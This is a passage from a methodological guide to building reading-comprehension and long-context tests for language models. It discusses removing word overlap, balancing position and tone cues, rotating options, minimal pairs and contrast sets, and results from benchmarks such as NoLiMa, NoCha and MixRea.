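In another variation, they tried to distract the model with a sentence that contained a word from the question, "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper". With this sentence added, the longest text on which GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its short-text score fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. They argue that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier parts of its input, is worse at picking out the relevant sentence in a long text when none of its words match the question.

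A needle can also stand out for reasons unrelated to the question. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a popular needle test that hides sentences such as "One of the special magic numbers for [word] is: 7392041." Such a sentence differs noticeably from ordinary prose, which gives a model a strong signal to remember it, and weaker models got nearly flawless scores. NoLiMa's needles are less odd, but a remark about where Yuki lives may still stand out in a book about other people. A passage written for the test can make the evidence part of the story.

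### How newer models do

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues tested newer models on some of NoLiMa's needles, in texts of up to a million characters (roughly 240,000 tokens). One needle says that a character is vegan. The one-hop question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals, and the two-hop question asks who cannot eat brandade, a dish of salt cod. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models gave only an answer.

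| Model | One hop, 10,000 characters | One hop, 1 million | Two hops, 10,000 characters | Two hops, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 69 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 50 | 63 | 25 |

Each score comes from 16 trials, so one answer changes the score by about six percentage points, and all the needles are about veganism or lactose intolerance. Within those limits, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash no longer needed shared words to find a one-hop needle. The one-hop version is probably too easy for their stronger successors. Gemini 3 Flash's two-hop scores varied between 56% and 94% with no clear trend as the text grew, so its errors seem to come from making the association rather than from finding the needle.

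Many smaller models still depend on matching words. In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) report that Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model from NVIDIA, scored 1.0% on NoLiMa at 128,000 tokens. Its score rose to 24.8% when a selection method first picked out the parts of the text most relevant to the question. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that as the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa, but only from 85.2% to 75.4% on a more ordinary question-answering task.

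Removing shared words doesn't remove similarity of meaning. Banerjee and colleagues also ranked the lines of each text with an embedding model, a program that scores how close two texts are in meaning. In the million-character texts, which had about 5,700 lines, the needle was always in the top 96 for one-hop questions and in the top 890 for two-hop questions. A vegan and a fish dish are related in meaning, and a system can use that relation to narrow its search before it does any reasoning. Test authors can run the same check on their own items. Evidence that ranks near the top is easy to find even when its ROUGE score is zero.

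### Why short and long texts give different results

By 2024, AddDoc's distractors no longer lowered the scores of prompted models, which suggests that these models had stopped relying on matching words. A year later, however, NoLiMa found large losses when matching words were missing. The two results are compatible because AddDoc tests whether shared words in a distractor mislead a model, while NoLiMa tests whether a model can find the evidence without shared words.

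In a short text, a model can take in every sentence, and a matching word matters only if it leads the model to choose the wrong one. In a long text, the matching word also helps the model find the right sentence among thousands. NoLiMa's results fit this account. GPT-4o made the required associations almost every time in texts of up to 1,000 tokens, and Llama 3.3 70B found the relevant sentence in long texts when the question repeated its words. The combination of length and missing overlap lowered accuracy, and adding misleading word matches lowered it further.

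Removing word overlap between a question and a one-page passage will probably not lower a strong model's score much, but it is still worth doing because it rules out word matching as an explanation for a correct answer. In a long document, removing overlap also tests whether the model can find the evidence, so a low score may reflect a failed search instead of poor comprehension. Asking the question again using the evidence's wording, as Modarressi and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two.

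A model can retrieve the right evidence and still not use it. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) places a scene at the start of a document and an ambiguous sentence at the end, up to 128,000 tokens of filler later. In one item, a warehouse stores sacks of beans and a worker later "spilled the beans", which here means that actual beans fell on the floor. The analysis covers the items that a model misread when the scene was missing. When asked directly about the scene, eight current models identified it at least 98.9% of the time. But the scene corrected DeepSeek V4 Pro's reading in only 80.6% of cases, compared with 100% for the best models.

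### Ways to remove the overlap

The simplest method is to paraphrase the question. "Which ship did local politicians decide to finance?" has the same answer as the original ferry question, but it shares only the word "to" with sentence 1 and nothing with the other four. A paraphrase must keep the exact meaning. "Which ship did local politicians decide to pay for?" suggests a purchase, which favors the Halcyon.

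Rewording alone could make earlier models answer wrongly. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) mentions rules by Ribeiro and colleagues that did this by changing the wording of test items but not the meaning. The effect seems smaller on later models, since GPT-4 scored only slightly lower on CofCA's back-translated passages. But translation tends to leave names and numbers unchanged, and these are the most useful words for a search. An author can replace a name in the question with a description, such as "the town's older boat" for the Petrel, provided that the description doesn't give away the answer.

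Jiang and Bansal advise keeping the last part of a multi-hop question unspecific. Their example asks what government position was held by the woman who played a certain film character. The words "government position" could fit many people, so they don't lead straight to the answer the way a more specific phrase would, such as "voted by the IFFHS in 1992", which fits only one sentence.

Question writers tend to reuse the words in front of them, so another method is to show them a different account of the events from the one the test-taker reads. In DuoRC, a benchmark that Saha and colleagues published in 2018, the writers see one summary of a film and the test-taker answers from another. For the ferry passage, a writer who saw only the note "Politicians chose to mend the old boat and not replace it" could hardly copy "council", "vote" or "annex" into a question. But two accounts seldom contain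 exactly the same facts, so someone has to check that the test-taker's passage answers each question.

A test writer can leave the question unchanged and repeat its words elsewhere in the passage as bait, so that word overlap becomes a poor guide to the evidence. For example, the writer could add the sentence "The council across the bay voted to fund a third ferry, the Marlin", which contains all four content words of the ferry question. The question must then make clear which council it means, or the item will have two defensible answers.

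Bait can create a new cue if every item contains it, because a model could then do well by avoiding the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Jiang and Bansal worried about a similar regularity when they added the extra document for each new name, although their trained models did not seem to exploit it. Some items should therefore leave the matching words next to the right answer.

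### When missing overlap tests knowledge instead

The main fault of these methods is that, once the shared words are removed, the reader needs outside knowledge to connect the question to the evidence. A model that fails the Dresden question may have found Yuki's sentence but not known that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden. The brandade question is worse, since many people who read well have never heard of the dish.

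Modarressi and colleagues account for missing knowledge by comparing each model's score on long texts with its score on short ones. If GPT-4o gets 99.3% of the items right in a short text, missing knowledge cannot explain a lower score in a longer one. This comparison works for tests of long texts, but a test built on a one-page passage has no shorter version to use as a baseline. Its author can instead ask the knowledge question separately ("In which city is the Semper Opera House?") and exclude from the score any item whose background fact the model doesn't know.

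A model may also know the fact and fail to apply it. When Banerjee and colleagues asked models for a brief explanation before the answer and left the rest of the task unchanged, accuracy on two-hop questions rose by 12 points on average. The explanation gave the models no new information, so some of their earlier mistakes were not due to missing knowledge.

Banerjee and colleagues tried supplying the missing fact by adding a sentence to the text which says that brandade is made with salted cod. Their prompt in this test also required the models to cite the lines they used. With the added sentence, GLM-5.2 answered correctly 79% of the time on average. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 50% at 10,000 characters and 25% at a million under the same prompt. The added sentence contains the word "brandade", so it also restores part of the overlap, and it is unclear from this result whether the fact or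 the matching word helped.

Reading tests are usually better when they rely on ordinary vocabulary. The reworded ferry question and the rewritten sentence 5 require a reader to know that politicians sit on a council and that an annex is a set of pages attached to a report. Nearly every adult reader of English knows what a council is made up of, and an author who doubts that readers know "annex" can write "appendix" instead.

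## Balancing position and sentiment

In the ferry passage, praise points to the wrong answer. If every item worked that way, a model could do well by choosing whatever the text criticises. The cue should carry no information about the answer, so that a model gains nothing by following or avoiding it.

Suppose a cue marks one of *k* options in every item, and the marked option is correct in a fraction *p* of the items. A test-taker who always chooses the marked option scores *p*, and one who avoids it and guesses among the others scores (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1). Both scores equal chance only when *p* is 1/*k*. If the cue is praise and the praised option is never correct, avoiding it raises a guesser's score from 25% to 33% on a four-option test, and from 50% to 100% on a two-option test.

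Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to depend on a cue by putting a passage about the correct answer before each HotpotQA question. The trained model scored almost 100% on new questions with such a passage, 13% on questions without one, and close to 0% when the passage was about a wrong answer. A copy trained without the extra passages scored slightly above 60% in all three conditions. Their training method makes the model reason in internal numbers instead of words, which may have made the effect larger. A test in which the cue always pointed to a wrong answer would have revealed this model's reliance on the cue, but a model trained on such items could presumably learn to avoid the answer the cue points to.

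### Where the evidence lies in the passage

Position can mean where the evidence appears in the passage or where the correct option appears in the list. Each needs its own remedy, because shuffling the options does not move the evidence.

In SQuAD's development set, passages have about five sentences, and 34% of the answers are in the first. To test what a model would learn if every answer were there, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT on only the 28,263 training questions with first-sentence answers. It scored 85.8 F1 on test questions with first-sentence answers and 12.1 on the rest. BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored 88.7 and 88.6 on the same two groups, so the benchmark's actual imbalance did not visibly lower scores.

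Liu and colleagues published the best-known result for prompted models and long inputs in 2024 and called it "lost in the middle". According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), accuracy was high when the evidence was at either end of the input and low when it was in the middle.

Newer models vary in how much position affects them. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted a paragraph of invented facts into text from Balzac's novels, at ten depths and ten text lengths. Averaged over the lengths, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found the facts almost perfectly at every depth. GPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% at the midpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the U most clearly, and its accuracy on questions that required inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle. Three of these four were their developers' smaller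 models, so the strongest current ones may do better. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that further training on long texts made one model much better at using evidence from the middle.

Since the weak spot varies, an author can't avoid it by keeping evidence away from one part of the text. It is better to place the evidence at equal intervals:

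1. Choose the depths, for example 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way through the text.
2. Make one copy of each item for each depth, and move only the evidence.
3. Check that every copy still makes sense and has the same answer.
4. Report accuracy at each depth as well as the average.

NoLiMa varies the position of the evidence by placing it at 26 depths in the text. The total length has to stay the same, or a drop in accuracy could come from the longer text. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) kept the length constant by using a Wikipedia passage about llamas as filler. Accuracy was generally higher with the evidence at either end, though it varied less with position for two Qwen3 models than for the Llama models.

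The question should also stay in one place. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) moved a maths problem, including its question, into the middle of about 8,000 tokens of other problems. One Qwen model then solved 4% of the problems, and Kimi K2.5 solved 40%. When a second copy of the problem was added at the end, all nine models came within four points of their usual accuracy for problems placed there. We can infer little from those failures about where a model can find evidence, because the model also had to find the question.

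Moving a sentence within a short passage can change its meaning. If sentence 5 of the ferry passage came straight after sentence 1, the next words would be "The harbour master agreed", and he would seem to be agreeing with the list of repairs. To avoid this, the author would have to write "The harbour master also wanted the Halcyon". Where no such rewording works, the author can vary the depth from item to item instead, but then a low score at one depth may mean only that those items were harder.

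The order of the candidates is a separate cue. The passage names the Petrel last, and a model could choose a ferry by position alone. In a set of two-candidate items, about half should therefore name the correct candidate first.

Some summaries of position effects leave out recall in the middle of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports a "recency gap", which is recall near the question minus recall at the opening. A model that does equally well at both ends but badly in between would have a gap of zero, so readers need the score at each depth.

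### Where the correct option stands

Test writers tend to put the correct option in some positions more often than others, whether they write the options by hand or with a model. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten models each write 480 four-option reading questions from BBC news articles. Every model distributed the correct answers unevenly, and D was usually the least common position. Telling the models to balance the positions almost removed the bias in DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro but helped smaller models less. Assigning the positions with a few lines of code after the questions are written is more dependable than instructing the model.

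Options such as "all of the above" are hard to shuffle because they refer to the other options. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) examined a sample of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions. An option of this type was the correct answer to 41 of them, and in 37 of those it was at D. They also had GPT-4.1 mini judge each option on its own, so that position could not influence it. Its accuracy on questions with D as the answer was still low, at 77.4%, but rose to 82.6% when "all of the above" questions were excluded. The low accuracy at D was therefore partly due to the content of these options, and test authors should leave them out.

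Making each position correct equally often removes the test author's bias, but the model may still prefer a letter. *Maya a1* (2026) points out that any remaining effect of order then comes from the model. *Rotation* achieves this balance by asking each question once for every starting point of the list. Four options appear in the orders ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA, so each option appears once in each position. A model that always picks the first option listed gets exactly one of the four right, which is chance level.

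Park and Lee (2026) give an example from a small model, Phi-3-mini, in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. The question is what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. With "heat" first, the model answers A and is right. In the other three orders it still answers A and is wrong. A test that used only one order could have counted the correct answer as knowledge.

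Two figures summarise the results of rotation. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model picks a different answer text when the options are reordered. The *placement range* is the gap between the model's highest and lowest accuracy when all the correct answers are placed under each letter in turn. Ok and colleagues tested 41 openly available models on 12 benchmarks, including part of RACE. On the benchmarks with at least three options per question, the placement range averaged 16.7 points.

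Accurate models can flip on fewer questions. Each question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its *k* rotations, so the flip rate cannot exceed *k* times the error rate. A model with 95% accuracy on four-option items can flip on at most 20% of them. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Tamba's test of four commercial models, which detected position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. An easy test may therefore fail to reveal a model's position bias.

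Much of the apparent order effect in recent commercial models is ordinary inconsistency, meaning that the models sometimes change their answers even when the order stays the same. Ok and colleagues asked three of these models 535 MMLU questions, once in each rotation of the answer options and a second time in the original order. The table shows how often two answers to the same question differed.

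| Model | Same order asked twice | Two different orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order of the options changed than when the same order was repeated. A test author who rotates the options should also repeat one order, or the rate of changed answers will overstate the effect of order.

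A model can be equally accurate at every answer position and still be sensitive to the order of the options. Hanna and Feng found that Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 54.7% of MMLU questions when it answered directly and on 53.3% when it reasoned first. Reasoning barely changed the flip rate, but it cut the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions from 5.6 points to 0.8. A report should therefore give both the flip rate and the accuracy for each position.

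Averaging the scores from all rotations is also safer than merging the answers into one. When Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. Part of the apparent gain in consistency therefore came from models repeating wrong answers.

Changing the position of the correct option does not help if its content makes it recognisable. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on legal questions with the question text withheld, and placed the correct option in each of the four slots in turn. The models' average scores stayed within 2.2 percentage points of those in the original order. Whatever the models recognised in the correct options moved with those options, as tone can.

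### What tone gives away

Tone here means whether the wording is favorable or unfavorable. A model that relies only on this cue could choose the option whose tone matches the passage, such as a cheerful ending for a cheerful story, or choose whatever the passage praises.

There is little direct evidence about tone cues in reading tests. The clearest test of the matching rule, which picks the ending whose tone matches the story, is in *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), which introduced the Story Cloze Test. Each item has four sentences of a story and two possible endings. In one, Karen enjoys a concert with her new roommate, and the endings are that they became good friends and that Karen hated her. The rule picks the correct ending there, but it was right on 49.2% of the whole test set. Matching the tone of only the story's last sentence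 scored 52.2%, and always choosing the first ending scored 51.3%.

The benchmark still had tone cues. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, found more negative words such as "hates" in the wrong endings and more enthusiastic punctuation in the right ones. A simple classifier that saw only the two endings picked the right one 72.4% of the time. It used length, word sequences and fragments of words, so its score doesn't show how much of the 22 points above chance came from tone. The same person wrote both endings of each pair, so the difference came from the task of writing a wrong ending. An author who writes the correct option and then invents distractors will probably introduce a similar difference.

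Negation is better documented as a cue. Niven and Kao found it in an argument benchmark, and *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) found that "not" strongly predicted the correct option in Cs-Ex, a three-option commonsense benchmark. Models fine-tuned on the options alone scored 82% and 85%, compared with 33% for chance, although they probably also used words other than "not". Negation also makes tone harder to label, since "not a bad boat" is mild praise that contains an unfavorable word.

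The closest evidence on irony comes from people reading social media posts. In focus groups for *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), readers took emphatic wording and emoji as sincere unless there was more than they expected, in which case they suspected sarcasm. This suggests that irony could separate the tone of the words from their meaning, but the study did not test comprehension items or language models. Nearly all the other evidence comes from benchmarks built for language models, and research on how to write exams for people may be more informative about tone.

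Little is known about how much models use tone, so the cautious course is to cross it with correctness, so that each combination of tones is correct equally often. The author should label the tone of the words, not the intended meaning, because a cue-only rule uses only the words. For example, if a harbour master sarcastically calls a ferry's third breakdown "another triumph", the label is favorable.

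### Balancing 80 items

Crossing is easiest when every item offers the same four types of option. For the ferry passage, the question could be what the council voted to pay for, with these options:

- buying the Halcyon (praised ferry, favorable tone);
- suing the Halcyon's builders (praised ferry, unfavorable tone);
- restoring the Petrel (criticised ferry, favorable tone);
- scrapping the Petrel (criticised ferry, unfavorable tone).

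The passage has three favorable adjectives and two unfavorable ones, so its tone counts as favorable. The correct option, restoring the Petrel, matches that tone but concerns the criticized ferry.

The table shows four invented versions of an 80-item test built like this. The upper rows count the items in which each type of option is correct, and the lower rows give the accuracy of cue-only rules. The first three rules each narrow the choice to two options. A model following one of them guesses between the two, so its expected accuracy is half the share of items in which either is correct. In the first draft, for example, the correct option matches the passage's tone in 34 + 14 = 48 items, so a model that guesses between the tone-matching options scores 48/80 × 1/2 = 30%.

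| | First draft | Praise reversed | Cues balanced separately | Cues crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praised thing, matching tone | 34 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Praised thing, other tone | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Criticised thing, matching tone | 14 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Criticised thing, other tone | 14 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| *Rule: match the tone* | 30% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| *Rule: choose the praised thing* | 32.5% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
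| *Rule: choose the criticised thing* | 17.5% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| *Rule: praised thing and matching tone* | 42.5% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The first draft looks only slightly unbalanced when each cue is tested alone, but a model that combines the two scores 42.5%. Reversing the praise is worse, because choosing the criticised thing then scores 50%. In the third version, each cue alone scores exactly at chance, but the two combined score 50%. BERT used many weak cues in Niven and Kao's study, which is a reason to check combinations of cues as well as single ones.

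To get from the first draft to the last version, the author has to change 14 items in which the praised thing with the matching tone is correct. Two of them should move to the second row and six to each of the next two. There are two ways to move an item:

- **Change the facts.** If the annex were a list of purchases and named the Halcyon, "buying the Halcyon" would become correct, and the ferry item would move from the third row to the first.
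- **Change the tone around the evidence.** If the passengers had been crossing "by a cold, crowded, unreliable bus", the passage would have more unfavorable adjectives than favorable ones. The answer would stay the same, but its tone would no longer match, and the item would move from the third row to the fourth.

The counts need not be exactly equal. If an author assigned the correct options at random, the last rule's accuracy on 80 items would typically be within about five points of 25%. But exact balance takes little extra work here, and it can include position. Each of the four types is correct in 20 items, so the author can put the correct option at each letter in five of them. If those five items each place the evidence at a different depth, every combination of type, letter and depth occurs exactly once.

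That arrangement balances the test but leaves only 16 items at each depth. With so few items, a model with a true accuracy of 75% would often score 11 points too high or too low. To compare depths, the author needs the copies with moved evidence, which give 80 results for each depth.

A model can still use a cue in a balanced test, but the cue will hurt as often as it helps. The author should report accuracy for each of the four types, just as for each position. A model that scores 90% when the praised thing is correct and 60% when it is not has an unremarkable average of 75%, but the difference suggests that praise is influencing its answers.

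## Writing questions that turn on an implicit distinction

Balancing the cues stops a model from profiting by tone or position, but the question still has to give the model something to understand. An implicit distinction can do this. The author works in four steps:

1. Choose two things that readers tend to confuse, such as urging and funding, believing and knowing, or permitting and requiring.
2. Write a passage that lets a careful reader tell them apart, and leave out words such as "instead" or "only thought" that would announce the difference.
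3. Ask a question whose answer depends on the difference, without naming the difference in the question.
4. Work out what a reader who missed the difference would answer, and make that a wrong option.

The table applies the steps to the ferry passage and to two other invented texts.

| Difference | Text | Question | Correct answer | Answer of a reader who misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urged or funded | The ferry passage | What did the council vote to pay for? | Repairing the Petrel | Buying the Halcyon |
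| Believed or knew | Anna told the crew that the tide would turn at six. She was reading last year's table. | When did the tide turn? | The text does not settle it | At six |
| Permitted or required | A notice opened the slipway to residents on Sundays. Ines, a resident, stayed at home that Sunday. | Did Ines break a harbour rule? | No | Yes, by staying at home |

Many questions about the same passages would fail the third step. For example, "Which ferry was noisy?" has the same answer whether or not the reader notices that the council funded something other than what the engineer urged.

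The tide question is unusual because its correct answer is that the text leaves the matter open. Such questions are worth including because models tend to commit to one reading too early. In one item from *The LALA Benchmark*, a test of literary and linguistic analysis, a speaker promises "a ton of backstory" and hears the reply "Drop the lore man". "Drop" can mean release or abandon. According to *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), the models settled on an intention and an attitude that the short exchange does not establish, although one had mentioned the other meaning.

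### Wrong options that show what went wrong

One wrong option catches the reader who misses the distinction. The other two can also be informative if the question writer gives each a fixed relation to the text. *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) orders four kinds of option by how much understanding each one shows. Its example is a paragraph about Bolivia's exemption from a 1961 drugs convention, with a question about the convention's purpose.

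| Kind of option | Drugs convention | Ferry passage |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct | Regulating international drugs policy | Repairing the Petrel |
| B: misreads the right evidence | Discussing whether Bolivians may chew coca leaves | Buying the Petrel |
| C: uses evidence from another part of the text | Discussing the status of Bolivia's constitution | Buying the Halcyon |
| D: has no support in the text | Negotiating the extradition of drug traffickers | Repairing the Halcyon |

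The letters stand for kinds of option, and the author still shuffles the order in which the test-taker sees them.

In the ferry item, a reader who chooses "buying the Petrel" has connected the vote with the annex but missed that the annex lists repairs. "Buying the Halcyon" comes from sentence 1 and suggests that the reader mistook a recommendation for a decision. No sentence supports "repairing the Halcyon", so a reader who chooses it has probably guessed or mixed up the two boats. Each ferry and each action appears in two options, so none stands out. Berzak and colleagues similarly advise that the four options should all have similar wording or all have different wording, that their lengths should be comparable, and that B should not simply be the opposite of A.

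They wrote 486 questions of this kind about articles from the *Guardian* and tested people and RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained on reading questions. The table shows the percentage of the time that people and RoBERTa chose each kind of option.

| Reader | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 86.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Online participants | 80.7 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
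| RoBERTa without the passage | 37.2 | 19.0 | 19.9 | 23.9 |

With the passage, both made the errors in the order that the scheme predicts. Without it, RoBERTa chose D more often than B, so B's frequency among the errors came from reading the text, not from the wording of the options. Removing only the evidence for the correct answer cut RoBERTa's accuracy to 41.1%, nearly as low as its accuracy without the whole passage. Its score without the passage was still 12 points above chance, but lower than the 47.1% from the same test on RACE.

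A single wrong answer is weak evidence, because a model that guesses will sometimes choose B. The shares of B, C and D answers over a whole test are more informative. A model with many B errors finds the relevant sentences but misunderstands them, while a model with many C errors is probably using the wrong part of the passage.

### Changing one detail

As with the car-wash puzzle, a right answer alone doesn't show that the model detected the distinction. To test that, the author needs a *minimal pair*, two items that differ in one small detail and have different correct answers. The distinction should depend on that detail. In the ferry passage, the detail is the description of the annex, and three versions of sentence 5 use the same four answer options.

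| Sentence 5 | Correct option |
|---|---|
| The annex, a list of repairs, named one vessel, the old and noisy Petrel. | Repairing the Petrel |
| The annex, a list of boats for sale, named one vessel, the old and noisy Petrel. | Buying the Petrel |
| The annex, a list of boats for sale, named one vessel, the Halcyon. | Buying the Halcyon |

A model that assumes the council did what the engineer urged gets only the last version right. A model that guesses at random among the four options gets all three versions right once in 64 attempts on average. A fourth version, in which the town repairs a new ferry it hasn't bought, would make little sense.

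*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from pairs to groups. A *contrast set* is a test item together with one or more slightly edited copies, most of which have a different correct answer. The edits are small so that the answer changes but the surface cues stay the same. In one item, the question is how often a man called Tom drinks, which neither version of the text states. The original describes him as "now a dissolute alcoholic". In the edited copy he "keeps very healthy habits", so "every other night" is no longer a likely answer.

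They edited ten existing benchmarks and tested a strong model of the time on each. The table shows the five that consist of questions about a text. The last column gives the share of contrast sets in which the model answered the original and every edited copy correctly.

| Benchmark | Original items | Edited items | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
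| DROP (counting, sorting and arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref (what a phrase refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES (applying a described effect to a new case) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO (how long, how often, when) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

To check whether the edited items might simply be harder, members of the team answered part of the test themselves, with different people writing and answering the items. Their scores fell by 3 points on ROPES and 7 on Quoref, while the models' scores fell by about 15 on both. A fair part of the model's loss on Quoref may therefore come from harder or less clear items. The team did not run this check on DROP, where the loss was largest and some edits deliberately added a reasoning step. But the model scored higher on questions with an added step (67.5 F1) than on those where the edit changed the order of events (47.3 F1). In the original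 benchmark, questions about which event came first usually followed the order of the paragraph, so the model may have learned to rely on that order.

All these models learned from the benchmarks' own training examples and are long out of date, but the method is less dated. Gardner and colleagues advise that the test's authors write the edits themselves, since they know what the items should measure, and do so without looking at a model's answers, because otherwise the edits start to target that model's quirks. For most benchmarks, an edit took one to three minutes. They also point out that a contrast set can only reveal failures, because a model that passes three versions of the ferry item might fail a fourth that nobody wrote.

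### True and false claims about novels

The NoCha benchmark applies minimal pairs to whole books. For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked people who had recently read a novel to write a true and a false claim about the same event in it, so that accepting either claim means rejecting the other. Nearly all of the 67 novels came out in 2023 or 2024. The model receives the full book and one claim at a time, and gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly.

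One pair of claims on the NoCha website is about *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that the character Nusis cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that she succeeds. She fails because the key is really the cure for a poison. A reader who understands this can judge both claims at once, but a model searching for a sentence about portals may find nothing decisive.

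Scores on pairs aren't directly comparable with scores on single claims. A model that guesses has a 50% chance of judging each claim correctly, but only a 25% chance of judging both claims in a pair correctly. A model that calls every claim true also scores 50% on single claims, but it scores 0% on pairs.

Above that level, one score does not determine the other. Suppose a model labels 70% of single claims correctly on a test with 100 pairs, so it makes 60 errors on 200 claims. If every error falls in a different pair, the model gets 60 pairs wrong and its pair score is 40%. If the errors always come two to a pair, it gets only 30 pairs wrong and its pair score is 70%. In general, when the accuracy on single claims is *a*, the pair score lies between max(0, 2*a* − 1) and *a*. If the errors were independent, the pair score would be roughly *a*², here 49%.

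GPT-4o, the best model in the original study, was right on 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones, but on only 55.8% of the pairs. The lowest pair score compatible with those two figures is 53.4%, so it did almost as badly as it could have. Its results on the 617 pairs it attempted break down as follows:

- both claims right: 344 pairs;
- both claims labelled true: 134;
- both claims labelled false: 124;
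- both claims wrong: 15.

GPT-4o gave the same label to two contradictory claims in 42% of the pairs. Other models favored one label. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly labeled 83.5% of the false claims but 55.3% of the true ones, which suggests that it tends to answer "false" when uncertain. None of the openly available models labeled both claims correctly in 25% or more of the pairs.

Scores have risen since. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview led in early 2025 with 67.4%. That score is not quite comparable with GPT-4o's, because the benchmark gained 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024, according to NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*. Newer models have largely mastered the public sample, but this is weaker evidence because the sample uses classic novels, which a model may remember.

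A model can get a pair right without reasoning soundly. Karpinska and colleagues read the explanations that models gave for correctly labelled claims and found mistakes in 17% of those from Claude 3 Opus and 66% of those from Gemini 1.5 Flash. They checked claims individually, and scoring in pairs removes some of the correct labels reached by luck, though probably not all.

Pairing can itself become a shortcut if the test-taker knows about it. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that matches each scientific claim with a genuine table or figure and with a slightly altered copy that refutes it. The paper's system judged both correctly in 72.2% of pairs when it treated each one separately. When it compared the two copies and accepted whichever supported the claim better, it scored 93.5%, although its reading of the tables had not changed. Knowing that exactly one member of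 a pair is true also raises the score for pure guessing from 25% to 50%. The development file revealed even more, because it always listed the genuine version first. A test author should therefore present the two halves in separate conversations and shuffle them.

### DetectBench and MixRea

*DetectBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build a large test from implicit evidence alone. It contains 3,928 multiple-choice questions based on detective puzzles. Annotators marked the relevant details in each story, 4.55 on average, and the chain of inferences leading from them to the culprit. None of these details shares distinctive words with the question, so a model has to recognise that they matter.

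People answered 74.1% of a sample of the puzzle questions correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 56.5%. When the prompt also listed the relevant details, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose only to 64.8%. Failing to notice the evidence therefore explains some of its errors, but it still got more than a third of the questions wrong when given the evidence. These figures date from January 2024 and are of historical interest. The puzzles also require a reader to combine several clues from across a text, which is a separate difficulty.

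*MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the implicit part. The researchers began with short stories that each had several questions in an earlier dataset. They kept one question unchanged and worked the condition from another into the story, where it looks like a passing detail. Each answer option names two events, one for the question and one for the hidden condition.

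An invented example shows the pattern. Nora misses the last train, and the story mentions that her phone battery is dead. The question is what happens if she has no money for a taxi. The options could be:

- she walks home, and her sister hears nothing from her until she arrives (correct);
- she walks home after ringing her sister (contradicts the hidden condition);
- she takes a taxi, and her sister hears nothing from her until she arrives (wrong on the question);
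- she walks home and sees a film poster (ignores the hidden condition).

The benchmark has 2,246 such questions on 673 stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 21 models tested, answering 67.9% correctly. Its choice fitted the explicit question in 91.4% of cases and the hidden condition in 76.5%. The other models also did worse on the hidden condition, most of them by a wider margin. The models tested were the leading ones of 2024 and early 2025, so the strongest current models may do better.

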